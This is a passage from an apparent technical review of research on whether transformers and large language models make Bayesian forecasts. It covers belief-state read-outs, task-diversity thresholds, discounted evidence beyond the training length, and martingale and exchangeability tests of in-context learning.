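Feder and Urbanke also caution that a matching loss doesn't establish that the network computes a posterior. They propose a simpler account of how a transformer could imitate one. For coins with a uniform prior, the exact forecast requires only the numbers of heads and tails and the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads and n is the number of tosses. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, can count the heads and tails, and later parts of the network can learn the rule from the training data. For a Markov chain with independent rows, attention can pick out earlier occurrences of the current token and count what followed them. This account remains a hypothesis for the more complicated sources that Feder and Urbanke study.

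In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues compared the memory of recurrent networks with that of Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two slot machines. A Bayes-optimal agent predicting coin flips, for example, only needs to remember the number of heads and tails. The researchers trained a separate network to translate the contents of one memory into the other, then checked whether the translated contents led to the right outputs.

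Translating the recurrent network's memory into the Bayes-optimal agent's worked well, but translating in the other direction gave less accurate outputs for some tasks, probably because the recurrent network retains more information than it needs. For example, heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different memory states, in which case the counts alone can't determine the state. Discarding the order of the flips would not reduce the training loss.

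In the slot-machine tasks, translating the memory contents often worked about as well for untrained networks as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large recurrent network with random weights reaches a different state after almost every history, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from that state. The untrained networks did not act like Bayes-optimal agents, so recovering the right statistics from a network's memory doesn't establish that the network computes with them.

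Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use a more restrictive read-out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They train transformers on hidden Markov models, which are sources that move at random between a few hidden modes and emit a token at each move. Every sequence comes from the same source, so the network can store the source's probabilities in its weights, but it has to infer the current mode from the tokens. The belief state is the probability of each mode given the tokens so far.

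One of their examples repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. Before the first token, the three positions in the cycle are equally likely, so the forecast for a 1 is 50%. After the tokens 0 and 1, the next token must be the random bit, because no other starting position in the cycle can produce 0 and then 1. After the tokens 1 and 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The forecast is 50% in both cases, but the belief states differ, and so do the forecasts after one more token. If that token is a 1, for example, the one after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and random in the second.

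The main experiment uses a source with three modes and three tokens, whose possible belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer at each position and fitted weighted sums of them to the probabilities of the three modes. This read-out is linear, so it cannot do much calculation itself. It reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting, the read-out placed every input near the centre of the triangle. Without shuffling, the read-out's accuracy improved gradually during training, so the random starting weights don't explain the result.

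A second source has many belief states that give the same next-token forecast. Its belief states could be read from all layers together but not from any single layer. This is reasonable because the last layer only has to supply the next forecast and can drop other distinctions. Distances between the true belief states matched distances between the read-out states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts. This contrast is less striking because Shai and colleagues fitted the read-out to the belief states rather than the forecasts. The more important finding is that the network distinguishes between belief states that give the same next-token forecast.

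A successful linear read-out shows that the network holds the information in a simple form. Prediction doesn't require this form. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly even though its belief states can't be read out linearly. Trained transformers still developed the linear form. This result comes closer to premise 3 than matching forecasts do, because a table of forecasts would not distinguish between belief states that give the same forecast.

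The read-out doesn't show that the network uses the belief state to make its forecasts, or that it obtains the belief state by Bayes' rule. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updating. Researchers can test whether the network uses the belief state by changing the internal values that the read-out depends on and checking whether the forecast changes as it should. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with pre-trained language models that predict hidden Markov models. Some of the values they found drive the forecasts. But they also found relevant information in earlier layers that the later computation bypasses, so they conclude that separate tests are needed for whether information can be read out and whether the model uses it.

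Dai and colleagues also trained a small transformer on a single hidden Markov model with three modes and three tokens. One layer was enough to predict about as accurately as the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. The network's attention fell mostly on a few recent tokens, and its output weights were almost the same as that predictor's. It seems to calculate each forecast afresh from a short window, whereas a Bayesian observer would update a belief from the first token onwards. Using a short window can work well if older tokens add little information about the current mode.

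*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes another alternative to exact updating. In its data, each new token depends on just one earlier token, which may be one or more places back. The probability of each distance differs between sequences, so the network has to infer these probabilities from the input. The exact Bayesian forecast uses their posterior means, which have no simple formula.

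D'Angelo and Flammarion construct a three-layer transformer that performs a single step of mirror descent, an optimization method. For each token so far, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each distance produced that token, starting from equal probabilities each time. It then sums the results and applies a softmax to get its estimated probabilities. They prove that this is a first-order approximation to the Bayesian forecast. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch closely matched the construction's forecasts and attention patterns.

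One step of mirror descent can closely approximate the posterior mean after one token but overshoot it after ten. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and each new token depends on the token either one or two places back, which it copies with probability 0.9. The prior on the probability that the distance is one is uniform. After one token that matches the token just before it but not the one two places back, the posterior mean of that probability is 63.3%, and one step of mirror descent with a step size of 1/3 gives 63.0%. After ten such tokens, the posterior mean is 90.6%, and one step of the same size gives 99.5%.

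Training can adjust the step size to suit the sequences, and D'Angelo and Flammarion report that deeper networks perform about as well as several steps. A network that works this way could be ε-Bayes for a small ε even though it holds only a single estimate of the chances and doesn't represent how uncertain that estimate is.

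## Small networks that depart from the Bayes-optimal predictor

A network can predict differently from the Bayesian predictor for its training prior when that prior covers a large but finite number of tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers that did worse than this predictor on their training tasks but much better than it on new ones.

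### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Each task is a linear regression problem defined by a list w of eight coefficients. An example has eight random inputs x and a target y, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus noise with variance 0.25. A sequence contains 16 examples from one task. The network predicts each target from its inputs and the earlier examples, and the loss is squared error.

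Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a normal distribution. Each training sequence used one of these tasks, picked at random, with new inputs and noise. The network therefore saw the same tasks repeatedly, each time in a new sequence.

We can compare such a network with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor uses the training prior, which gives each of the M tasks equal probability. It estimates w as an average of the M tasks, weighting task i in proportion to exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²), where Sᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. This average is the posterior mean, so no predictor has a lower expected training loss.

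The generalizing predictor's prior is the normal distribution that the tasks came from. Its estimate is the ridge regression estimate, which with a single coefficient is Σxy/(Σx² + σ²). The predictor does not depend on which M tasks the experimenters drew.

Suppose each task is a single coefficient, and the training tasks are 1 and −1. After ten examples with x = 1 and an average target of 0.5, the generalizing predictor's estimate is 5/10.25, or about 0.49. The memorizing predictor's estimate is almost exactly 1, because a coefficient of 1 makes these targets e⁴⁰ times more probable than a coefficient of −1 does. If the true coefficient is 0.5, more examples will not help the memorizing predictor, because its prior rules out every value except 1 and −1.

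### The task-diversity threshold

The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it performed like the memorizing predictor, close to optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its errors moved towards those of the generalizing predictor. The memorizing predictor also approaches the generalizing one with more tasks, because they fill more of the task space, but the network approached it with far fewer.

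Raventós and colleagues tested whether more training data pushes a network back towards the memorizing predictor, which has the lowest training loss. They increased the number of sequences per task while keeping the tasks the same. With between about 1,000 and 16,000 tasks, the extra data made the networks more like the memorizing predictor. From about 33,000 tasks, it made them more like the generalizing predictor, on both training tasks and new ones. The number of tasks at which this effect reverses is the task-diversity threshold. Sampling continuations, as described in the previous section, also recovers this threshold.

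Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was memorizing the tasks imprecisely by comparing it with a predictor whose prior replaces each task with a small normal distribution around it. Even with the best width for these distributions, the predictor did worse on new tasks than the network. When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, networks above the threshold matched the optimal predictor for that distribution, so transformers don't simply do ridge regression by default.

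The threshold rose only in proportion to the number of coefficients, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 coefficients to about 66,000 with 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold.

Other kinds of task diversity matter besides the number of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses another measure of diversity for linear functions and also finds a switch from a specialized solution to a more general one. However, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive the exact error of a simplified transformer on regression tasks and show that adding training tasks can increase the error if the test tasks vary mainly in directions in which the training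 tasks vary little.

### What "non-Bayesian" means here

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it is not Bayes-optimal for the training prior. But it is close to Bayes-optimal for a normal prior. That prior has full support, so the generalizing predictor is non-dominated if every list of coefficients counts as a state. Their result does not affect Premise 1.

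The result is harder to reconcile with premise 2. Suppose only the training tasks count as states, and return to the case where their coefficients are 1 and −1. After one example with x = 1 and y = 3, the generalizing predictor estimates a coefficient of 3/1.25 = 2.4. Replacing every estimate above 1 with 1 and every estimate below −1 with −1 would never increase the error on either training task and would sometimes reduce it, so the generalizing predictor is dominated. With eight coefficients, we can do the same by moving each estimate to the nearest weighted average of the training tasks.

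Training measured the loss only on the M training tasks, but produced a policy that closely resembles one that is dominated on those tasks. With tens of thousands of tasks, the possible improvement may be tiny, and a network of this size may be unable to compute the better policy. Either way, the removal of dominated policies cannot explain why training produced the generalizing predictor.

### Generalizing first, memorizing later

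Below the threshold, a network can come close to the generalizing predictor early in training and move away from it later. Madhur Panwar and colleagues had noticed this transient generalization in regression, and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied it in a two-layer transformer. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of the generalizing predictor and then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. With very few tasks, the networks went straight to memorizing, and with 362 or more they generalized and stayed that way.

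| Network | Layers | Where generalizing takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 2 | Between 128 and 362 tasks |
| Raventós and colleagues, small | 4 | Between about 2,000 and 4,100 tasks |
| Raventós and colleagues, main | 8 | Between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks |

The figures are not strictly comparable because Carroll and colleagues looked at how networks behaved at the end of training, Raventós and colleagues looked at the effect of extra data, and the noise levels differed. But capacity probably explains part of the difference, since Raventós and colleagues found in separate tests that making their small network deeper or wider raised its threshold.

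To explain the change of course, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights. To leading order, the posterior concentrates around the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ log n,

where n is the number of training samples. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity and is roughly the number of weights that a solution effectively uses. Suppose the memorizing solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 10. The generalizing solution then has the lower total until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, which happens at about n = 9,100. If the difference in loss is only 0.005, the switch comes at about n = 19,800.

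As the number of tasks grows, the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss shrinks, and we expect the predictor to become more complex because it has more to store. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ from how much the loss rises when the weights are moved slightly from their trained values. In networks that memorized, λ grew with the number of tasks and overtook that of the generalizing networks at about the number of tasks where transient generalization begins. It stopped growing above 32 tasks, possibly because networks trained on more tasks than that had memorized them only roughly.

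The formula describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, and Carroll and colleagues use it only for qualitative predictions. It predicts that networks should eventually switch to the memorizing solution, which has the lower loss for any finite number of tasks, but networks above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have had too little capacity or training, that they may have become less able to change, or that gradient descent may really differ from Bayesian inference, but they leave the question open.

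### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn this trade-off into a model that predicts a network's outputs. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on draws from a finite set of urns. In each setting they treat the network's forecast as a blend:

forecast = p × memorizing forecast + (1 − p) × generalizing forecast.

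The weight p depends on the number of training steps N and on the tasks, but not on the input:

log [p/(1 − p)] = γNᶜΔL − log 2 × (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ).

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the memorizing and generalizing predictors by the size of their code and data after compression. Since the memorizing predictor's data include every task, K_M grows with the number of tasks. Early in training the complexity term dominates and p is small. As N grows, the loss term dominates instead.

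Wurgaft and colleagues fit the parameters γ, c and β to the networks' outputs. In ordinary Bayesian updating, c would be 1, because each new sequence adds the same amount of evidence on average. They use a value below 1, which they derive from the way a network's loss typically falls more slowly as training goes on.

With these three parameters, the model accounts for a whole set of training runs, including runs and stages of training left out of the fit. Its predictions match the networks' with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification. These averages cover 72 sets of conditions, which vary in network width, input length and task dimension.

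The model also predicts that a network will switch from generalizing to memorizing when the two terms are equal. If c is one half, doubling the ratio of the complexity difference to ΔL makes the time to the switch four times as long. In the urn experiments, this time did grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, but the last two switches observed came later than predicted.

Wurgaft and colleagues object to calling the generalizing predictor non-Bayesian. One reason is that it is Bayes-optimal for another prior. Another is that if simpler predictors are more probable a priori, choosing the generalizing predictor can be rational even though the memorizing one has a lower training loss. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a bias towards simplicity and a less than proportional use of evidence.

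This applies the Bayesian interpretation to the training process instead of the network. In the formula for p, the hypotheses are the two predictors and the evidence is the training set, as in the work that treats gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler. The trained network doesn't trade off loss against complexity when it processes a sequence, so a good fit doesn't support premise 3, which is about beliefs inside the network. A good fit also suggests a different explanation from premise 2, since the formula includes a preference for simple predictors but no test for dominance.

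The prior over predictors was chosen to explain behaviour already observed, but the fitted model also predicts behaviour in conditions that weren't used to fit it, so the prior isn't only a rationalization. The model is less informative about a new architecture, because wider networks memorize more and the model reproduces this only with a different β for each width.

### Whether the threshold is permanent

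In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks kept moving slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks. They take this to refute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above a threshold number of tasks, more training only makes a network generalize better. If they are right, the threshold is the number of tasks above which the switch to memorizing takes longer than anyone has trained. But Raventós and colleagues trained their small network on about a billion regression sequences, and its threshold did not move. Both observations may be right, since the tasks and networks differ.

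Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, find evidence of a real limit in a third setting. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict Markov chains with ten states, drawing each training sequence from one of a fixed set of chains. At first the network predicts from how often each state has occurred. With few chains, it then memorizes them. Above a certain number of chains, it abruptly starts to predict from which states have followed the current one, the best method for a new chain. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to which of two circuits develops faster, where a circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out one method.

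Between this threshold and a second, higher one, K₂, generalization is still transient. The time until the network memorizes grows roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains, so halving the distance to K₂ makes generalization last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues propose that above K₂ the network never memorizes, because it can't reliably store and retrieve the chains. In this setting, limited capacity would then answer the question that Carroll and colleagues left open.

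Gibson and colleagues found the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average over many inputs and measuring how much the forecasts changed. The generalizing circuit is an induction head, a two-layer mechanism known from earlier work. Attention in the first layer records which state came before each position. Attention in the second layer then finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the states that followed them.

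The memorizing circuit also starts by recording pairs of neighbouring states, but its second attention layer pools them over the whole sequence into a representation of the chain. The last part of the network combines this representation with the current state to retrieve the stored probabilities.

So premise 3 fits the memorizing network better. Its circuit represents the hidden task, though that representation doesn't have to be a posterior over chains. An induction head only has to count, and it doesn't need to represent how probable each possible chain is. But we can't tell from behaviour alone which circuit a network has, because a simplified model of the memorizing circuit can also generalize under some architectures.

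### Falling behind in long inputs

A network can also have the right prior and still underuse the evidence. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measure this by counting examples. Their networks learn functions made of sine and cosine waves, with a hidden number of frequencies between 1 and 10. The Bayes-optimal predictor fits a ridge regression for each possible number and averages the ten predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Joo and Klabjan trained each network on sequences of 50 examples and tested it with up to 100, in nine combinations of signal strength and noise.

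The performance ratio is the number of examples the network needs to reach a given error, divided by the number the Bayes-optimal predictor needs. Joo and Klabjan rank target errors by how demanding they are compared with the errors the network achieves with different numbers of examples.

| Target error (percentile of the network's own performance) | Mean performance ratio |
|---|---|
| Up to 30th | At most 1.1 |
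| 70th | About 1.2 |
| 99th | About 1.45 |

The network needs about 19 examples on average to reach the 30th percentile, so it is close to optimal when examples are few. In that range it also beats standard methods that select a single number of frequencies. For the most demanding targets, those methods do better than the network. In about a fifth of the combinations, the network misses the target even with three times as many examples as the best of those methods needs.

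Joo and Klabjan trace the inefficiency to the Bayes gap, the part of the error that the Bayes-optimal predictor would avoid. The unavoidable part keeps falling as examples accumulate, but the gap levels off after the first few. Suppose the unavoidable part is 1/t after t examples and the gap is always 0.01. To reach a total error of 0.11, the optimal predictor needs about 9 examples and the network needs 10. To reach 0.03, the optimal predictor needs about 33 and the network needs 50. The network never reaches 0.01, which the optimal predictor reaches after 100 examples.

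The performance ratio can therefore rise steeply even though the network gets no further from the Bayesian answer. In this example, its Bayes regret is 0.01 at every length, whether after 10 examples or 100.

Joo and Klabjan call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning. Their theorem shows that the inefficiency must grow as targets become more demanding, except under conditions they consider unrealistic. However, the theorem assumes that the gap never falls below some positive level. Larger networks and longer training sequences narrowed the gap but did not change this pattern. Inputs longer than those in training explain only part of the problem. With 50 examples, the network reaches about the 60th percentile on average, where the ratio is already above 1. Most of the rise to 1.45 comes after that, with inputs longer than any in training.

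### Discounting the evidence

*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly what happens beyond the training length for one kind of transformer. The task is like that of an insurer who knows how many accidents each of n drivers had last year and wants to estimate each driver's underlying accident rate. How much to trust one driver's count depends on how much the rates vary among drivers, which the insurer has to infer from all the counts together. The unknown distribution of rates is the state, and the network trains on many such distributions.

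Cannella and colleagues prove that the Bayes policy for almost any training prior is non-dominated in this problem. A standard alternative, which estimates the distribution of rates by maximum likelihood, is dominated in many cases.

Their transformer receives no information about the order of its inputs. Its estimate for a driver depends only on that driver's count and on the proportions of the counts in the input. If we double the input by repeating the list of drivers, the estimates don't change, although a Bayesian who thought the repeated entries were new drivers would become more confident. A network trained on n drivers therefore gives the same estimates for a longer list as it would for a list of n drivers with the same proportions of counts.

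This amounts to using an α-posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

α-posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodᵅ.

With α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with α = 0 the evidence has no effect. For the network, α is the training length divided by the input length. Suppose we train a network of this kind on sequences of 32 flips of coins with a uniform prior, then give it 320 flips with 50 heads. Then α = 0.1, and the network makes the same forecast as it would for 5 heads in 32 flips, which is 6/34, or about 0.176. The full Bayesian forecast is 51/322, or about 0.158.

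To test this on trained networks, Cannella and colleagues used simple training priors for which they could calculate every α-posterior. They varied the training length and the input length, and the α that best matched the network's estimates was close to the predicted ratio each time. The theory also explains why longer inputs eventually stop helping. The error from not knowing the distribution of rates depends mainly on the training length, however long the input is.

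The argument requires a transformer that ignores order. Most language models receive information about position, as did the networks of Joo and Klabjan, so we can't assume they discount evidence in the same way.

### Another prior, a weaker update, or no single prior

Networks trained above the task-diversity threshold update fully, but from a wider prior than the training prior. This is visible on new tasks, where the memorizing and generalizing predictors give clearly different answers.

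A weaker update is harder to tell from another prior. For a coin with a uniform prior, the forecast from the α-posterior after h heads in n flips is

(αh + 1)/(αn + 2) = (h + 1/α)/(n + 2/α).

With α = 0.1, this is the forecast of someone who updates fully but starts as though they had already seen ten heads and ten tails. At a single input length, both descriptions fit equally well. But α changes with input length, so the prior that would justify the forecasts changes too, as it does for the statistician who minimizes the worst-case risk. The simpler description is that the network has one prior and discounts the evidence.

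A network partway between memorizing and generalizing may have no single prior. Suppose it blends the forecasts of the two coin predictors equally, as the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues predicts at the moment of the switch. One predictor allows only coins with a 20% or 80% chance of heads, and the other has a uniform prior. After 14 heads in 32 flips, they forecast about 20% and 44%, so the blend is 32%. A Bayesian who began by giving both priors equal weight would forecast 44%, because these flips are about 43 times less probable under the two-coin prior than under the uniform one, leaving the two-coin prior with little weight.

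The blend also gives heads–heads–tails a slightly higher probability than heads–tails–heads, 8.169% against 8.167%. Any prior over coins with a constant chance of heads would give the two sequences equal probability. The difference is tiny, so such a network could still be ε-Bayes on typical sequences. It would depart most clearly from the Bayes-optimal predictor on sequences like the one with 14 heads, where the two predictors in the blend disagree and the flips strongly favour one of them.

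The gap that Joo and Klabjan measured could belong to any of these types. They note that it levels off much like the gap for a predictor that gives the ten possible numbers of frequencies equal weight, whatever the examples suggest. A network that worked this way would update its estimate of the function but not of the number of frequencies. The size of the gap can't establish that the network does this, because predictors with very different faults can be equally far from the Bayes-optimal predictor.

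## Large language models tested for Bayesian consistency

Nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal forecasts for a large language model, because nobody knows the prior behind the web pages and books it was trained on. Researchers therefore give these models tasks in which Bayesian forecasts must have certain properties, whatever the prior, and check whether the models' forecasts have them.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

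If a coin's flips are independent and its chance of heads, θ, is constant, the order of the flips carries no information about θ. A Bayesian who knows the flips meet these conditions therefore makes exchangeable forecasts, which give the same flips the same probability in any order. Under a uniform prior, for example, heads–heads–tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails–heads–heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that if forecasts are exchangeable for sequences of every length, they are the posterior predictive for some prior over θ.

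Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, derive two conditions that exchangeable forecasts must meet. The forecast must not depend on the order of the examples in the input, and it must stay the same on average if the model first adds its own samples to the input (the martingale property).

Someone with a uniform prior who has seen 5 heads in 32 flips forecasts heads with probability 6/34. If they draw an imaginary flip from this forecast and treat it as real, the forecast rises to 7/35 after heads and falls to 6/35 after tails. The average is still 6/34 × 7/35 + 28/34 × 6/35 = 6/34. An imaginary flip holds no information about the coin, so it shouldn't move the forecast in a predictable direction.

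Forecasts that fail either test are not Bayes for any prior over θ. But forecasts can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. Suppose someone starts with a 50% forecast for heads and moves it a tenth of the way towards each result. From a forecast of f, the average next forecast is 0.9f + 0.1f = f, so the martingale property holds. But the forecast depends on the order of the results, since it is 49.5% after heads then tails and 50.5% after tails then heads.

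### The first systematic test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which newer models have since replaced. In the coin task, the prompt stated that the flips were independent and had the same unknown probability of heads. It then listed 20, 50 or 100 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, and the model continued the list 200 times.

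Falck and colleagues compared the share of heads in the first and second halves of the continuations. Under the martingale property, the two shares differ only by chance. They also tested whether a head in the continuation raised the probability of heads by the same amount for the next flip and for a later one. They compared the results with the range that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would produce 95% of the time.

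When the continuations were half as long as the original list, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Violations became more frequent when the continuations were twice as long as the list. When Llama 2 and Mistral added 1,000 flips to a list of 100, their samples drifted steadily towards heads. Replacing the digits for heads and tails with random words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" made no important difference.

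The models did worse with numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. When the true mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. But GPT-3.5's samples varied too little to be Bayesian. Their variance was only 0.71, and a Bayesian's forecast must have a variance above 1 because uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread of the numbers themselves.

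Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' implied beliefs about a fair coin narrowed as the list of flips grew. The beliefs of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 narrowed more slowly than a Bayesian's would. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the list was short. A strong prior near 50% could explain that overconfidence, but not why GPT-3.5's beliefs were too wide when the list was longer, because such a prior would have kept them narrow.

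In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) advises social scientists who use language models to simulate survey respondents to generate each respondent separately instead of adding earlier ones to the prompt. Madden recommends this because models can fail a consistency test. Before a model has generated any respondents, its forecast for the 200th should match its forecast for the 20th.

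### What a violation rules out

Falck and colleagues conclude that a model failing their tests is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". This is too strong, because the tests rule out only priors under which order doesn't matter.

Suppose a Bayesian is 90% sure that a sequence comes from a coin with a uniform prior on θ, and gives the other 10% to strict alternation, with either side equally likely to come first. After heads–tails–heads–tails, the probability of alternation is 62.5% and the forecast for heads is 81%. After heads–heads–tails–tails, alternation is impossible and the forecast is 50%, although the counts are the same. The martingale property also fails, because extending the alternating sequence by one flip sampled from the Bayesian's own forecast lowers the average forecast for heads on the next flip from 81% to 19%.

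Language models are trained on text, in which order nearly always matters. Even when a text says that coin flips are independent, somebody may have made them up, and people who do this tend to alternate between heads and tails too often. A good predictor of text has to allow for this. A model that fails the tests might therefore be updating correctly from a prior that includes such text, or it might represent order as irrelevant but be unable to forecast accordingly. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

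Later training also changes what the model's probabilities mean. Developers usually train a model on text first and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses. Suppose a model puts the chance of a coin landing heads at 70% and earns a reward for each correct guess. The best policy is to guess heads every time, so training pushes the probability of the token "heads" towards 100%. That probability no longer expresses the model's belief about the coin, but the policy is still Bayes-optimal for the new loss.

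This may partly explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the study, generally did worst. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 and Mistral also failed some of the tests.

### What order effects cost in log loss

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects refute exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that these effects can worsen predictions only slightly. They measure this in code length, the number of bits needed to compress a sequence using a forecaster's probabilities, which is roughly the forecaster's total log loss. As with the training loss, the average excess over a Bayesian predictor is the KL divergence between the two sets of forecasts.

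If the order of the examples is irrelevant, we can split this excess into two parts:

average excess of a single order = excess of the averaged forecast + cost of order effects.

The averaged forecast is the mean of the model's forecasts over all orders. The second part is never negative, because log loss is convex. Suppose the correct forecast is 50%, and the model forecasts 58% after half of the orders and 42% after the rest. The averaged forecast is right, so the first part is zero, and order effects add 0.019 bits of log loss per forecast. A model that forecasts 58% after every order has the same added loss, but none of it comes from order effects.

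Chlon and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model family, against a Bayesian predictor that starts as though it had seen half a head and half a tail. After 256 coin flips, the loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits higher for the one with 14 billion. These scores are for model forecasts with 1% of a uniform guess mixed in to prevent extreme losses.

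The excess of 0.020 bits is 2% of the one bit needed to encode a fair coin flip, but it is much larger than the roughly 0.003 bits that not knowing θ adds to the exact predictor's loss after 256 flips. The smaller model's forecast was therefore only about as good as the exact predictor's would be after 32 flips. Averaging over orders reduced the divergence to about 0.002 bits. Chlon and colleagues computed this figure with the two forecasts swapped in the KL formula, so we can't subtract it from 0.020, but it suggests that most of the excess came from order effects.

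Excess loss was larger on harder tasks. When the smaller model had to predict the next digit in a noisy linear relationship, its excess loss after 100 examples was 0.13 bits with one input variable and 0.32 bits with two. In a test on questions with unordered pieces of evidence, averaging over orders reduced log loss about ten times as much for Qwen2.5 as for Llama 3.1.

A model with low log loss can also drift in the way Falck and colleagues observed. Suppose a model's forecast is always one percentage point above that of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Near 50%, this adds only 0.0003 bits per flip to its log loss. But if the model starts from 25 heads in 50 flips and samples 500 more, its forecast rises by about 2.4 percentage points on average, because the extra heads it samples count as evidence in later forecasts. Long continuations can therefore reveal errors that hardly affect the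 log loss. In terms of the approximate theorem, such a model is ε-Bayes for a small ε, although no prior over θ gives its exact forecasts.

The order effects come from the information a transformer receives about each token's position. Chlon and colleagues reset the position numbers at the start of each example, so the smaller Qwen model could no longer identify which example came first. In a task where order was irrelevant, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, although the average loss rose slightly. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The model needs to be sensitive to order for many tasks, and it remains somewhat sensitive even when order is irrelevant.

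Chlon and colleagues could also read the number of heads and the number of flips almost perfectly from the smaller model's internal values. When they copied a small part of these values from one coin sequence to another, the forecast for the second sequence moved most of the way to the forecast for the first. Copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. This is evidence that the model uses the counts, but, as with the small networks, a model can use counts without representing a posterior over θ.

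### Answers that drift and settle

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 generate a long list of answers to the same question, sampling each answer from the model's probabilities for the options. After each answer, they recorded the model's probabilities for the next one. In their example, the probabilities averaged over many lists shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled.

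Two methods reduce the drift. Answer seeding prompts the model with the question several times in the ordinary way and places those answers at the start of the list. Fine-tuning trains the model's forecast for an early answer to match its average forecast for an answer a few places later. For Llama, fine-tuning took at most 20 training questions and also reduced drift on two benchmarks not used in training.

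Kim and colleagues compare the early drift to a burn-in phase, after which the model reaches its true belief. Their accuracy figures for Llama make this interpretation hard to accept. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its share of correct answers.

| Method | Everyday knowledge: accuracy | Everyday knowledge: calibration error | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: calibration error |
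|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78% | 0.11 | 61% | 0.25 |
| List without seeds | 50% | 0.13 | 46% | 0.18 |
| List with five seeds | 78% | 0.20 | 61% | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.07 | 62% | 0.16 |

Without seeds, the lists favoured the right answer much less often than ordinary questioning did. The belief a list settles on therefore depends on the prompt, and it can be worse than the one the model expresses when asked directly. Seeds restore the accuracy, as expected, since they are answers to the ordinary question. Calibration can also worsen when drift falls. On everyday knowledge, five seeds reduced the drift but raised the calibration error from 0.13 to 0.20.

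A model can also pass the test without using any evidence. Suppose it draws its first answer at random and then repeats it forever. Averaged over many lists, its probabilities never change, and its answers are even exchangeable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

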